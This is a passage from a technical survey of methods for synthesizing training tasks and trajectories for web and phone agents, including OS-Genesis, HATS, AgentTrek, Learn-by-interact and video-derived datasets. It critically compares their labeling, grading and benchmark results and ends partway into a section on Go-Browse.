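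A 2026 test was less favorable to NNetNav. *SynWeaver* compares datasets by fine-tuning the same Qwen3-VL-8B model on each and testing it on 226 tasks. The model, which had already learned about the WebArena sites' pages, started with a 14.2% success rate, and training on 1,000 NNetNav demonstrations did not change that. The same number of OS-Genesis trajectories raised it to 15.9%, and SynWeaver's own 822 pairs raised it to 19.9%. SynWeaver's data came from Google's much newer Gemini 3 models, so the test is better evidence about the datasets as they stand than about the order of synthesis.

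### Are retroactive instructions feasible by definition?

Retroactive instructions are guaranteed to be feasible only if they accurately describe what the agent did. But NNetNav's prompt asks the labeler to guess the instruction that a user gave, although no user gave one, and such a guess easily includes things the recorded trajectory doesn't show.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies a stricter standard. It writes new goals for attempts that failed at their original goal, and counts a new goal as valid only if the agent's observations support every factual claim it implies. Human raters found that 15.0% of the new goals were invalid when the system accepted them regardless of its confidence. With a confidence threshold and one model as judge, the share fell to 5.9% (10 of 169), and when a second, different model also had to agree, it fell to 2.9% (4 of 137). Because the last two counts are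 so small, the benefit of the second judge is less certain than that of the threshold.

These attempts had a definite goal from the start, so their trajectories are probably more coherent than those from free exploration, and NNetNav's error rate could be higher. The threshold also discarded good data, since raters considered 38.7% of the rejected WebArena pairs valid.

A trajectory can be a poor training example even when its label is accurate. Suppose the agent in the teapot shop adds the first teapot on the page without sorting by price, and it happens to be the cheapest. The label "Put the cheapest teapot in the basket" is feasible, and the final basket is correct. But an agent trained on this trajectory learns to take the first item, which will usually be wrong in another shop.

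Feasible tasks can also become infeasible over time. On travel sites, NNetNav prompted the exploring agent to choose dates from 1 to 3 January 2025. An instruction to find a room for those nights was feasible during the exploration, but no agent can carry it out now that the dates have passed. The recorded trajectory may still be useful for supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning needs goals that an agent can attempt again.

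### What a labeler must supply

Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, worked out when an agent can learn from such labels. In each round the agent receives a context s and an instruction x, and produces a response y, which could be a whole trajectory. A teacher then supplies an instruction x′ that suits the response, drawn from a fixed distribution P(x′ | y, s). The agent never sees a reward or a correct response. Its hidden reward is P(x | y, s), the probability that the teacher would have described the response with the original instruction. Regret is the total reward lost over T rounds compared with the best possible responses.

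In general, this kind of learning is too slow to be practical. If there are K possible responses, then for any algorithm there is a case in which regret over T rounds grows at least in proportion to √(KT). The proof uses a teacher who labels every response A or B with equal probability, except for one response that gets A slightly more often. An agent asked for A has to try the responses one by one to find it, because a label for one response gives no information about the others. Average regret per round is then of order √(K/T), which becomes small only when there are many more rounds than responses, and that will never happen when the responses are trajectories through a website.

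Learning becomes practical if similar responses get similar labels. Misra and colleagues express this as P(x | y, s) = f(x) · g(y, s), where f turns an instruction, and g a response, into a list of d numbers. The agent must already know g, and the true f must belong to a known class of functions. Their algorithm estimates f from past labels and favors responses whose value is still uncertain. Over T rounds, its regret grows roughly with √(dT), regardless of the number of possible responses, so average regret per round falls towards zero.

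The teacher's labels therefore have to be consistent and share enough structure to generalize from one trajectory to another. The teacher also has to use words the way users do, which the theory doesn't guarantee because it defines success by the teacher's own labels. If the teacher regularly labels reaching the delivery page as "Buy the teapot", an agent given that instruction earns full reward for stopping at that page.

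The agent in the theory looks for the response that best fits the instruction, while NNetNav's supervised fine-tuning copies whatever is common in the data. For an instruction g, the probability of a trajectory τ in the data, p(τ | g), is proportional to p_explore(τ) · p_label(g | τ). Suppose 10 explorations go straight to a teapot and 100 reach one through the help pages. The labeler writes "Put a teapot in the basket" for 90% of the direct ones and for half of the others, whose purpose is less clear. The training data then contain 9 direct demonstrations and 50 roundabout ones, so the agent learns mostly from the detours, even though every label is true.

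## Goals derived from single actions in OS-Genesis

NNetNav's labeler must infer one goal from a long series of clicks. In OS-Genesis, a model instead takes one action at a time and generates a larger goal that the action could serve. The goal therefore comes from exploration, but the trajectory comes from a new forward attempt at that goal, which may fail.

### From one click to a goal

A script first explores an app in an Android emulator or a website in a browser. It clicks, types and scrolls by fixed rules, and uses GPT-4o only to fill in text fields. Each action produces a triple ⟨s, a, s′⟩ of the screen before, the action and the screen after.

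GPT-4o then receives one triple at a time, with a red box around the element that the script used. For websites, it also receives a short description of the site and some example tasks. It returns three texts:

1. a low-level instruction ℓ for the recorded action, such as clicking a button to put a product in the cart
2. an analysis of what a user might do next on the new screen
3. a goal g that a user could complete there, with the necessary names, dates and other details

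The guessing begins in the analysis. In an example from the prompt by Sun and colleagues, the script clicks a plus button, which opens a menu with an option to create a document. The analysis then describes naming the document, writing in it and saving it, although the script did none of these things.

GPT-4o then attempts each goal, so the number of good trajectories depends on how often it succeeds. Sun and colleagues list this as a limitation. Their agents improved with more trajectories, but the gains leveled off. They suggest this was partly because GPT-4o could not turn every goal into a complete trajectory. NNetNav is less vulnerable to this problem because it keeps the trajectories it explored.

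### Grading attempts instead of discarding failures

GPT-4o also grades each attempt from 1 to 5, based on the agent's step-by-step reasoning and the last three screenshots. A 5 means that the agent completed the task without noticeable detours, a 3 that it completed part of it, and a 1 that it achieved nothing useful. During training, the probability of drawing trajectory i is proportional to its grade R:

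P(i) = Rᵢ / Σₖ Rₖ.

A perfect attempt is thus only five times as likely as a complete failure to be drawn for training. If the grades were spread evenly from 1 to 5, 40% of the draws would be trajectories graded 3 or lower, which did not reach their goals. The agent learns to imitate these trajectories despite their low grades.

Sun and colleagues keep these trajectories because incomplete attempts make up much of the data and contain useful steps. Their training method, which has two objectives, makes this choice more plausible. The first objective trains the agent to predict the next low-level instruction and action from the goal. The second trains it to predict the action from the low-level instruction without the goal, by minimizing −∑ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓₜ, earlier steps). A click correctly described as "open the sorting menu" is therefore a valid example for the second objective even if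 the agent never sorted anything. The first objective depends on the goal, so failed attempts can still give it misleading examples.

The researchers compared graded sampling with giving every trajectory equal weight and with keeping only the completed ones. They used AndroidWorld and AndroidControl, a collection of human-recorded phone tasks on which an agent predicts each next step. In AndroidControl's high-level setting, the agent sees only the overall goal, while in the low-level setting it also gets an instruction for the step. Graded sampling helped most on AndroidWorld and in the high-level setting. Keeping only completed trajectories slightly improved the agents on high-level tasks but made them worse at low-level ones.

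This seems to conflict with ZeroGUI, where the strictest judge produced the best agent. But an agent in reinforcement learning can replace rejected attempts with new ones, whereas filtering a fixed set of about 1,000 trajectories leaves less to learn from. ZeroGUI also had no separate objective for individual steps.

GPT-4o ranked the attempts in roughly the same order as human annotators did, with rank correlations of about 0.8 on both phones and websites. These correlations don't measure how many failed attempts received a 5.

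### Comparison with forward synthesis

For the forward baseline, GPT-4o saw the first screen of each app or site and some example tasks, then wrote goals and attempted them. A second baseline added self-instruction, in which GPT-4o wrote further goals after seeing three of the earlier ones. OS-Genesis and the first baseline each had 1,000 training trajectories, and the second baseline had 1,500. The success rates below are for Qwen2-VL-7B as the agent, with the approximate number of completed tasks in brackets.

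| Training data | AndroidWorld (112 tasks) | WebArena (241 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89% (1) | 7.47% (18) |
| Forward | 6.25% (7) | 7.05% (17) |
| Forward with self-instruction | 9.82% (11) | 5.39% (13) |
| OS-Genesis | 17.41% (19.5) | 10.79% (26) |

On AndroidWorld, OS-Genesis beat the two baselines by 12.5 and 8.5 tasks. The half tasks suggest the score is an average of several runs or includes partial credit. The gaps were similar with two other base models, InternVL2 with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

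The WebArena result is weaker. Qwen2-VL completed nine more tasks with OS-Genesis data than with forward data and eight more than without training, and differences that small could be due to chance when each task runs only once. The InternVL2 models also did best with OS-Genesis data, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Nearly all of Qwen2-VL's gain over forward data came from the forum and GitLab. On the shop, its success rate fell from 12.50% before training to 7.14% after training on OS-Genesis data. Forward data didn't help Qwen2-VL on WebArena, and the model did worse with the larger forward dataset than with the smaller one.

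As in NNetNav's comparison, the datasets differed in more than the order of synthesis. The forward proposer saw only initial screens, while OS-Genesis derived its goals from screens throughout the software. Sun and colleagues also describe grading only for the OS-Genesis trajectories, so some of the gap may come from better selection.

OS-Genesis's advantage has also varied in size between tests. In *HATS*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the released OS-Genesis agents on their own AndroidWorld setup and rebuilt the forward baseline. With Qwen2-VL-7B, OS-Genesis scored 11.50% and forward synthesis 10.43%, a difference of about one task. With the larger InternVL2 model, the gap remained wide, at 14.81% against 3.48%.

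AndroidControl tests whether the benefit carries over to unfamiliar apps, since OS-Genesis had explored only 20 of its 833 apps. Given only the overall goal, Qwen2-VL-7B predicted 44.5% of steps correctly after training on OS-Genesis data and 38.8% after training on forward-synthesized data. With an instruction for each step, the scores were 74.2% and 71.3%. The agent therefore learned more from the OS-Genesis data than the layout of particular apps, though the gains over forward synthesis were modest.

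### Why human-written instructions trained worse agents

Sun and colleagues also replaced the synthetic goals with human-written ones. They selected 500 instructions from AndroidControl's training set, all for apps that also appear in AndroidWorld, and had GPT-4o attempt them. Agents trained on these attempts did worse than agents trained on the same amount of OS-Genesis data.

The test shows that goals derived from the software in front of the agent fit that software better, but not that they are more realistic. People had written the AndroidControl instructions for other devices with other contents. "Delete the shopping list I made on Sunday" is an ordinary request, but on an emulator without such a list, GPT-4o can only search for it and give up, or delete something else. The researchers give this kind of mismatch as one explanation for the result and GPT-4o's misreading of the writers'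 intentions as another. Testing realism would require people to write instructions for the same emulators, and someone to judge which goals users would really have.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained agents on 1,000 AndroidControl trajectories in which people had carried out the instructions. Agents trained on OS-Genesis data reached a little over 80% of that group's average success rate. So AndroidControl instructions produced better agents than OS-Genesis when they came with human actions, but worse ones when GPT-4o attempted them on a different device. The problem in the first experiment was probably GPT-4o's attempts rather than the goals.

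The 80% figure can also overstate the benefit of synthetic data, because it appears to be a ratio of total scores, which include what the model could already do before training. For example, if a model scores 30% untrained, 45% after training on synthetic data and 55% after training on human data, synthetic data achieves 82% of the score that human data does but only 60% of the improvement.

### How varied the goals and actions are

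To measure diversity, Sun and colleagues converted each instruction into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated the average distance between the vectors. OS-Genesis had the most varied instructions of the synthetic datasets, on both phones and websites. They applied the same measure to the steps within the trajectories, and OS-Genesis again had the most variety. The human data had varied instructions but much less varied trajectories, which they attribute to people relying on a few familiar ways of doing things.

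Variety is useful if it exposes the agent to more of the software's functions. But the measure of variety also rises when the agent takes odd routes, and the route people usually take is often the best one to learn. The measure also doesn't account for whether anyone would want the tasks done.

The goals also contain more detail than forward ones. On phones, OS-Genesis instructions average 18.0 words, compared with 18.7 for human instructions and 9.6 for the forward baseline. The number of steps is about the same in all three, between five and six. On websites, OS-Genesis trajectories average 4.5 steps, about half the forward baseline's 8.7. The forward agent may have taken more unnecessary steps, or goals derived from one click may tend to require few steps beyond it.

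### Longer walks in GUI-ReWalk

Later systems mostly still explore before writing a goal, but they give the model more than one action to work from. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *GUI-ReWalk* that data from random interaction is varied but often doesn't lead to a meaningful result. Their system starts with a random walk through an app. A model then infers a goal from the screen where the walk ends, and an agent pursues that goal. If the agent gets stuck, the model revises the goal to something achievable. It can then propose a related goal in another app, where the process starts again. Finally, a model describes the steps and writes one instruction for the whole session.

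The resulting trajectories average 22.5 steps, compared with an overall average of 6.4 for OS-Genesis. But the prompts limit each new goal to two or three actions, so a long trajectory is largely a series of small tasks. Like some of NNetNav's longer instructions, it may not match anything a user would request as a single task. The cost also rises, from about $0.04 for a one-stage session to $0.62 for a four-stage one.

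The results are mixed. After training on this data, Qwen2.5-VL-7B predicted 64.2% of steps correctly on GUI-Odyssey, a benchmark of phone tasks that often span several apps, up from 46.3%. On high-level AndroidControl, its step success fell from 69.8% to 66.2%. In the low-level setting it rose from 85.0% to 96.3%, but Lin and colleagues report that the trained agent chose the right type of action only 91.7% of the time. A step with the wrong type of action should not count as a success, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong, or the two were calculated with different scoring rules. None of these tests has the agent complete whole tasks in live software, and none compares GUI-ReWalk's data with OS-Genesis data on the same base model.

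### Replaying the instruction in HATS

Shao and colleagues identify two faults in OS-Genesis-style data. Over 70% of the traces from random exploration consist of trivial actions such as opening a menu or going back. Instructions that a model writes in one try also often omit context that another agent would need. A plus icon, for example, may create an event on one screen and a contact on another.

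*HATS* addresses the second fault by replaying the instruction. After an exploration, a model selects a coherent stretch of actions A and writes an instruction for it. An agent then attempts the instruction from the same starting screen, which produces a new sequence B. The system calculates recall, the share of actions in A that have an equivalent in B:

R(A, B) = (actions in A with a match in B) / (actions in A).

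If the original stretch has five actions and the new attempt reproduces four of them, recall is 0.8. The system accepts the instruction and the new trajectory B if recall is at least 0.7 and the attempt runs properly. Otherwise a model adds the missing details and the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The same score guides the exploration. Each path receives a "hardness" reward of 1 / (R + 0.01), where R is the recall, so a recall of 0.8 gives a reward of about 1.2 and a recall of 0.2 gives about 4.8. A tree search then returns more often to actions with high rewards, while still trying ones it has rarely taken. This leads the search away from trivial clicks, but it can't distinguish an ambiguous button from a badly written instruction, since both lower the recall.

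With the same budget of 1,000 trajectories, *HATS* raised Qwen2-VL-7B's AndroidWorld score to 24.35%, compared with 11.50% for the released OS-Genesis agent. The two InternVL2 models also gained 10 to 11 points over OS-Genesis. On WebArena, *HATS* reported 23.28% for its own agent and 12.81% for OS-Genesis, but that comparison is less reliable because the agents were tested on different sets of tasks. Shao and colleagues got lower WebArena scores when they tried to reproduce OS-Genesis, so they used the published ones, which came from one test per task template. Their own agent attempted all 395 tasks on three sites.

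A separate test of the replays compared instructions written in one try with instructions revised over three rounds. Recall rose from 0.26 to 0.40, and the agent's success rate rose from 16.00% to 23.07%. These component tests used a subset of only 20 AndroidWorld tasks, so a gain of seven percentage points amounts to one or two tasks.

Revision can also make the instructions less natural. In the supplement to *HATS*, one instruction starts as a request to delete two recordings in an audio app. By the third round, it specifies which bookmark icon to tap, when to scroll, how to double-tap the second recording and where to find the trash icon. Another starts as a request to sort recordings by date and gains an extra step that selects a particular recording. Listing the clicks raises recall because it is the surest way to make an agent repeat them, but it gives the agent less practice at working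 out the steps itself.

### Systematic exploration in AutoSurfer

In *AutoSurfer*, Faisal, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that random exploration misses many of a site's functions, and that goals inferred from isolated actions can be ambiguous or refer to things that don't exist. Their system explores websites breadth-first, visiting every page it can reach in one move before going deeper. It opens menus to find hidden options, skips functions it has already found on other pages, and samples only a few links from any list of similar ones. It also records how it reached each page.

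When a series of at least three actions seems to form a task, a model writes an instruction based on the whole path. AutoSurfer uses OS-Genesis's prompts for this step and keeps tasks graded 3 or higher. An agent then attempts the task again, using the explored path as a hint, and the system discards attempts that fail or exceed 30 steps.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 24.23% of 194 WebArena tasks after training on AutoSurfer's data and 13.40% after training on OS-Genesis data, a difference of 21 tasks. It completed 19.59% after training on data from SynthAgent, which revises goals during the attempt, and 9.36% without training. AutoSurfer's tasks were also slightly more varied, with a diversity score of 0.777 against 0.746 for both OS-Genesis and SynthAgent.

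Faisal and colleagues also trained an agent on the raw explorations from the forum. It completed three of the forum tasks (11.54%), while an agent trained on the new attempts completed nine (34.62%). In NNetNav's experiment, by contrast, the original trajectories were better than new attempts at the same instructions. The results may differ because AutoSurfer's exploring agent never scrolls, so its trajectories lack an action that many tasks need. Another possible reason is that AutoSurfer used GPT-4.1 for the new attempts and gave it a known path as a guide, while NNetNav used the weaker GPT-4o mini without one. New attempts seem to help when the agent is likely to succeed.

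### Composing tasks from a map in SEE

*SEE* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing datasets consist mostly of short, error-free trajectories on fairly simple screens. Its system first maps an app as a graph, with screens as nodes and actions as links between them. A model then picks several screens, arranges them into subgoals and writes an overall instruction. A search algorithm finds a path through the graph that visits those screens in order.

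The map makes exploration much more efficient. Fan and colleagues counted how many actions it took to find the core functions listed in the manual for DingTalk, a workplace app. Their system found 20% of them in 59 actions and 80% in 397. Random exploration took 105 actions to find 20% and could not reliably reach 60%.

The trajectories average 14.8 steps and 24.6 elements per screen, compared with 6.4 and 14.5 for OS-Genesis. Training on them raised Qwen3-VL-4B's step success from 62.61% to 77.29% on SEE's own test, which uses different apps from the training data, and from 60.1% to 67.8% on high-level AndroidControl. Neither result includes a Qwen3-VL-4B agent trained on OS-Genesis data, so the gains don't show how much better the new data is.

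SEE builds its trajectories from recorded links instead of having an agent attempt each task, so mistakes in the map pass into the data. A model checks every link after the action, which reduced the share of incorrect links from 27.1% to 9.1% in a sample of about 500. At that rate, if errors were independent and all links equally common, only about a quarter of 15-step paths would have no incorrect links.

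The map also treats a shopping cart as the same screen before and after a customer adds an item. This keeps the map small, but a path may then combine steps that can't follow one another. In the teapot shop, the exploration might record a link to the checkout from a cart with an item in it. A path that reaches the cart without adding anything could still use that link, although a customer can't check out with an empty cart.

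## Tasks taken from tutorials and manuals

A tutorial is better evidence of what people want from software than a model's guess, because a person thought the task worth explaining. It also lists steps that presumably worked for its author. *Learn-by-interact* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from manuals because experts write them to address common concerns, so tasks based on them should cover most of what people do with a program. But tutorials overrepresent confusing tasks, such as canceling a recurring payment, because hardly anyone needs an article on simple ones, such as checking whether a parcel has arrived.

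### Replaying written tutorials in AgentTrek

*AgentTrek* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses tutorials for forward synthesis, with the tutorial's author as the proposer. Its pipeline has four stages.

1. Simple rules on keywords, length and web address reduce 20.8 billion entries in RedPajama, a public collection of web text, to 68.8 million. GPT-4o mini labels 90,000 of these as tutorials or not. A small classifier trained on the labels then selects 18.8 million likely tutorials.
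2. GPT-4o mini rewrites tutorials in a fixed format with the platform, the task, prerequisites, numbered steps and the expected result. It also works out the address of the site where the task takes place, which is usually not the site that published the tutorial.
3. GPT-4o receives all of this and attempts the task in a live browser.
4. GPT-4o also acts as judge, reading the task and the agent's reasoning and actions.

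The pipeline produced 10,398 accepted trajectories from 23,430 tutorials. The trajectories covered 127 websites and averaged 12.1 steps. Each accepted trajectory cost $0.55, less than half of what Wang and colleagues paid per human demonstration. Almost all of that money was spent on attempting the tasks, and about 60% of the attempts failed.

On 400 tasks, the agent succeeded 52% of the time with the written steps and 15.8% with only the goal. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps providing human planning, clear paths through nested menus and the address of the right page. Part of the gap may therefore come from the agent starting there.

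The judge agreed with human labels on 84.0% of 558 validation trajectories, and Xu and colleagues say it was often stricter than the human reviewers. Its prompt is lenient, though. An attempt counts as a success if the agent forgets to save its changes, completes one of two requested changes, or takes more than eight correct actions. Some exceptions make sense on live websites, where an agent shouldn't post real reviews, but the resulting pair is still falsely labeled a success. If the human reviewers followed similar rules, the 84.0% agreement rate doesn't count these cases as errors.

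Attempting each task also catches outdated tutorials, provided the judge detects the failure. One tutorial explained how to book a restaurant in Boston for April 22, but the agent opened the booking calendar in October 2024 and could not page back to April when it tried.

After fine-tuning on 6,000 of the trajectories, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 3.8% to 10.5% on WebArena, whose sites were not in the data. A 32B model reached 22.4%. On Mind2Web tasks from unfamiliar domains, a vision model predicted 42.1% of steps correctly after training on AgentTrek's data, 47.7% after training on Mind2Web's human data and 52.6% after training on both, so the model learned something from the tutorials that it did not learn from the human demonstrations.

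Coverage is a weakness, since 127 websites is few compared with the 150,000 for which InSTA proposed tasks. *Explorer* (2025) also criticizes tutorial data for containing too few information-seeking tasks.

### Demonstrations written without a website in Synatra

*Synatra* (Ou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) creates training examples from how-to articles without attempting the tasks. A language model reads an article from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and invents a specific task based on it, such as canceling an Amazon Prime payment on PayPal. It writes the actions as a short program. It then takes two consecutive actions and writes the HTML of a page that could have appeared between them. The page must show the effects of the earlier actions and contain the element that the next one needs. Each training example consists of the task, the earlier actions, the invented page and the next action.

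This can produce examples that would otherwise require an account with a real subscription, which PAE's prompt rules out. But nothing confirms that the steps would work on PayPal. The filters only check the format and use a model to predict whether the action would change the page.

Each example costs $0.031 and covers one step. An AgentTrek trajectory costs $0.55 and has about twelve steps, or $0.045 per step, so the saving per step is modest.

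Ou and colleagues also took real pages from a web crawl and had the model invent a task and the earlier actions for each page. To compare the two sources, they trained CodeLlama-7B, which solves no WebArena tasks without this training, on 9,000 examples from each source separately.

| Source of examples | WebArena success rate | Tasks solved (of 812) |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorials with invented pages | 1.48% | 12 |
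| Real pages with invented tasks | 3.33% | 27 |
| Both | 4.56% | 37 |

Real pages were more useful than real procedures in this test. But the tasks from tutorials were also less varied, so the invented pages may not be the only reason for the lower score.

With about 100,000 examples from both sources, CodeLlama reached 6.28%. Qwen2.5-7B improved by a similar amount, 6.7 points, after training on AgentTrek's 6,000 trajectories (roughly 73,000 steps). The models are too different for a firm conclusion, but the results don't show a clear advantage from attempting the tasks on real sites.

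Ou and colleagues also tried putting the tutorials directly in the agent's prompt. Adding the three most relevant articles raised Llama 3.1 8B's WebArena score from 4.06% to 4.20%, or about one more task. Written steps more than tripled the success rate in AgentTrek, but its agent was a stronger model and the steps were for the exact task and site. An article about returning an Amazon order doesn't show where the return button is in another shop.

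### New instructions for every part of an attempt

Learn-by-interact avoids this problem by collecting data in the software on which the agent will be tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes three tasks from each document and then attempts them. Many attempts go wrong, so the original instructions often don't match the trajectories. Su and colleagues therefore add a reverse step called backward construction, in which a model writes a new instruction describing what the agent did in each continuous part of the attempt.

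The number of parts grows quadratically with the length of the attempt. In an attempt with n actions, n parts begin with the first action, n − 1 begin with the second, and so on down to one that contains only the last action. The total is

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2.

A sequence of three actions contains 6 runs of consecutive actions, counting single actions and the full sequence. A sequence of ten contains 55, and a sequence of twenty contains 210. If an agent in the teapot shop opens the teapot category, sorts it by price and adds the first item to the basket, the instructions describing the six runs include "Sort the teapots by price" and "Put the cheapest teapot in the basket."

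These examples overlap heavily because all 55 parts of a ten-action attempt reuse the same ten actions. In an attempt with n actions, the action at position k appears in k(n + 1 − k) parts, so the fifth of ten actions appears 30 times and the first only 10 times. Without further filtering, training would give the most weight to the middle of each attempt.

Claude and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then check every example, and the pipeline keeps only those where both models rate the trajectory as coherent and the instruction as matching it. For WebArena, 3,967 attempts produced 32,319 examples, of which 10,456 passed. For OSWorld, 1,125 attempts produced 19,688 examples, of which 11,782 passed.

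To measure the effect of backward construction, Su and colleagues also trained models on data from the same pipeline with the original instructions left in place.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Original instructions | Backward construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codegemma-7B, WebArena | 3.3% | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| Codegemma-7B, OSWorld | 0.0% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| Codestral-22B, WebArena | 4.7% | 10.2% | 24.2% |
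| Codestral-22B, OSWorld | 2.2% | 5.4% | 11.7% |

Backward construction accounts for 14.0 of Codestral's 19.5-point gain on WebArena. It corrects instructions, but it also produces more examples and shorter ones. In another test, Su and colleagues limited each training set to 200 million tokens. Codestral reached 13.5% on WebArena with parts of fewer than five steps, 10.6% with parts of ten or more, and 15.4% with a mixture of lengths. The long parts did little better than the original pairs in the table, so much of the benefit may come from adding short tasks.

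Documentation for the right software was not enough here either. Adding relevant passages to Claude's prompt raised its score from 35.8% to 36.9% on WebArena and from 12.4% to 12.8% on OSWorld. Using synthesized examples instead raised it to 48.0% on WebArena and 22.5% on OSWorld.

These scores aren't comparable with AgentTrek's, because Learn-by-interact collects its data in the benchmarks' own environments. The method also depends on documentation, which Su and colleagues acknowledge may be incomplete or unavailable. A small shop with a single help page, for example, would give the proposer little material for tasks.

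### Recovering actions from screen recordings

Generating tasks from video tutorials is a form of reverse synthesis, because the person in the recording has already done the task and a model infers afterwards what the instruction could have been. Unlike NNetNav's exploring agent, this person had a definite purpose and often explains it aloud, so the model has less to guess. But a video doesn't record clicks and keystrokes, so a model also has to infer the actions.

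One method is an inverse dynamics model, which estimates p(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁), the probability of an action given the screens before and after it. Inferring a past action is easier than choosing the next one, because the second screen shows the result. For example, if a list of teapots is unsorted on the first screen and in order of price on the second, the action was probably sorting by price.

To train such a model, *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a program that operated live web pages and recorded about 600,000 actions, with the screens before and after each one. The model takes two consecutive frames and predicts one of six action types, a position on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid and any typed text. Song and colleagues used it to convert 53,125 videos about 69 applications into sequences of actions. Fine-tuning on these sequences raised open models' OSWorld scores by up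 to 11 points. Song and colleagues report that an earlier system, which chained several general-purpose tools, was only about 70% accurate.

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses two models to extract actions from videos. The first finds when each action starts and ends and what type it is, and the second reads the click position or typed text from the clip of that action. Both learned from OpenCUA's recordings, which include mouse and keyboard logs, so the method still depends on human data. GPT-5 then uses the screens and the narration to write a short reason for each step. The system extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos. The trajectories include these step-level reasons but no overall instruction.

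*Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu and colleagues, May 2026) does add instructions. It uses Gemini 3 Pro to list the tasks in up to four minutes of video at a time, with an instruction for each task and the time and type of every action. Gemini then uses sharper frames from half a second before, during and half a second after each action to find its exact position. The researchers started with the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos, selected 4.16 million of the videos and extracted 12.7 million trajectories.

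In a manual check of 200 actions, over 95% were correct. The trajectories average 9.7 steps, so if 5% of actions were wrong and errors were independent, about 61% of trajectories would have no wrong action. The check covered only actions that Gemini had reported, so it doesn't measure how many Gemini missed. Five raters gave the data 4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for VideoAgentTrek's. That score combines accuracy with variety and relevance to real tasks, so it isn't an error rate.

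*T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that the cursor is usually on the target just before a click, so an agent trained on that frame can learn to click wherever the cursor is. T2T therefore searches backwards for the latest frame in which the target is visible and the cursor is elsewhere. It also rejects videos whose makers marked the buttons with boxes or arrows. GPT-5.5 extracts the tasks and actions, and a second model locates each target or reports that it is missing. The resulting dataset has 45,049 trajectories, with 937,912 steps in total.

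A presenter's purpose can still differ from a user's. One T2T instruction is to demonstrate an app's dashboard, billing page and code review workflow. The instruction describes the video accurately, but few people would give it to an agent.

### How much the videos helped

The table shows the main results on multi-step work and individual steps. AgentNetBench tests individual steps from human-recorded desktop tasks, and OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of OSWorld. For VideoAgentTrek and Video2GUI, both columns include fine-tuning on curated data. For T2T, the first column shows the original model's results.

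| System | Test | Without video data | With video data |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAgentTrek | OSWorld-Verified | 9.3% | 15.8% |
| VideoAgentTrek | AgentNetBench | 64.1% | 69.3% |
| Video2GUI | AndroidWorld | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Video2GUI | OSWorld | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| T2T | AgentNetBench | 63.6% | 65.2% |
| T2T | AndroidControl, low-level | 72.6% | 80.4% |

Part of VideoAgentTrek's 15.8% comes from extra computation during the test, so the videos account for only part of the 6.5-point gain. Video2GUI's gains amount to ten tasks on AndroidWorld and about seven on OSWorld.

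Video2GUI's data worked only when combined with curated data. When Xiong and colleagues skipped the second stage of training, which used the curated data, their agent completed 6.0% of AndroidWorld tasks, down from 16.4% before it had seen any videos. The agent seems to learn from the videos what an interface contains and how it responds, but not how to carry out a user's request from start to finish.

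T2T's agent improved after training on video data alone, but its results are harder to interpret because Xie and colleagues did not test it on complete tasks in live software. About 90% of the net gain on AndroidControl came from scrolling, where accuracy rose from 19.1% to 64.6%, while accuracy on clicks fell slightly. On AgentNetBench, where the agent chooses each step itself, the gain was only 1.7 points.

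Videos widen coverage. T2T's data spans 5,696 applications and 2,349 web domains, compared with AgentTrek's 127 websites. The most common programs are still familiar ones such as Chrome, Visual Studio Code and Excel, presumably because more people make videos about popular software.

Outdated videos also cause less trouble than outdated written instructions. A recorded click still matches the screen recorded with it, even if the button has since moved, so the two remain a valid example of how to use that version of the software. But unlike AgentTrek, none of the three video systems repeats the actions in live software, so they can't catch extraction errors that way. They also don't provide a starting state from which an agent could attempt each goal again, so their data suits supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

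Knowledge from videos also transfers only partly to a particular target. Xie and colleagues found that the original model reached 84.1% when trained on about 6,000 examples from AndroidControl's own training set, compared with 80.4% when trained on about 350,000 examples from T2T. Training on both brought it to 86.0%, so the model learned something from the tutorials that it did not learn from the smaller set, though each AndroidControl example helped far more on average.

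## Exploring before proposing tasks in Go-Browse and Agent-as-Annotators

Tutorials describe software in general, but a proposer also needs information about the particular site. Go-Browse and Agent-as-Annotators gather it by exploring the site first, as in reverse synthesis, but they still write each instruction before an agent attempts it. Because they keep the forward order while giving the proposer much more information, they help show whether the order or the information matters.

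### Mapping a site in Go-Browse

Go-Browse treats a website as a graph in which each node is a URL and each edge is a trajectory from one page to another. It keeps a list of pages it has found but not yet explored, starting with the home page. It takes a page from the list, collects tasks and trajectories there, adds any new pages it reached, and moves on to the next. Gandhi and Neubig took the idea from Go-Explore, a method for difficult video games that returns to promising positions instead of starting every game from the beginning.

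Two agents propose tasks for each page, and both can click around before writing them. NavExplorer looks for neighboring pages and writes tasks that require reaching them. It runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for up to 15 steps. PageExplorer writes tasks for the page itself, such as finding a piece of information or changing a setting. It runs on both GPT-4o, for up to 20 steps, and Claude, for up to 10. Claude proposed almost twice as many tasks, but GPT-4o's content-changing tasks were more varied.

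In the teapot shop, NavExplorer would open the teapot category and write a task to go there. When Go-Browse later explored that page, PageExplorer could try the sorting menu and write "Put the cheapest teapot in the basket." The prompt requires specific instructions because an agent may later start from a different page. For example, "Print receipt for this order" is too vague because it doesn't identify the order.

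Returning to known pages widens coverage. In a comparison with 30 proposed tasks per site, the system visited 183 different URLs across five sites when it wrote all the tasks from one page per site. It visited 260 when it wrote two tasks from each of 15 pages per site. NNetNav's episodes, by contrast, share no information, so many of them revisit the same easily found pages.

### Three tries to show that a task is feasible

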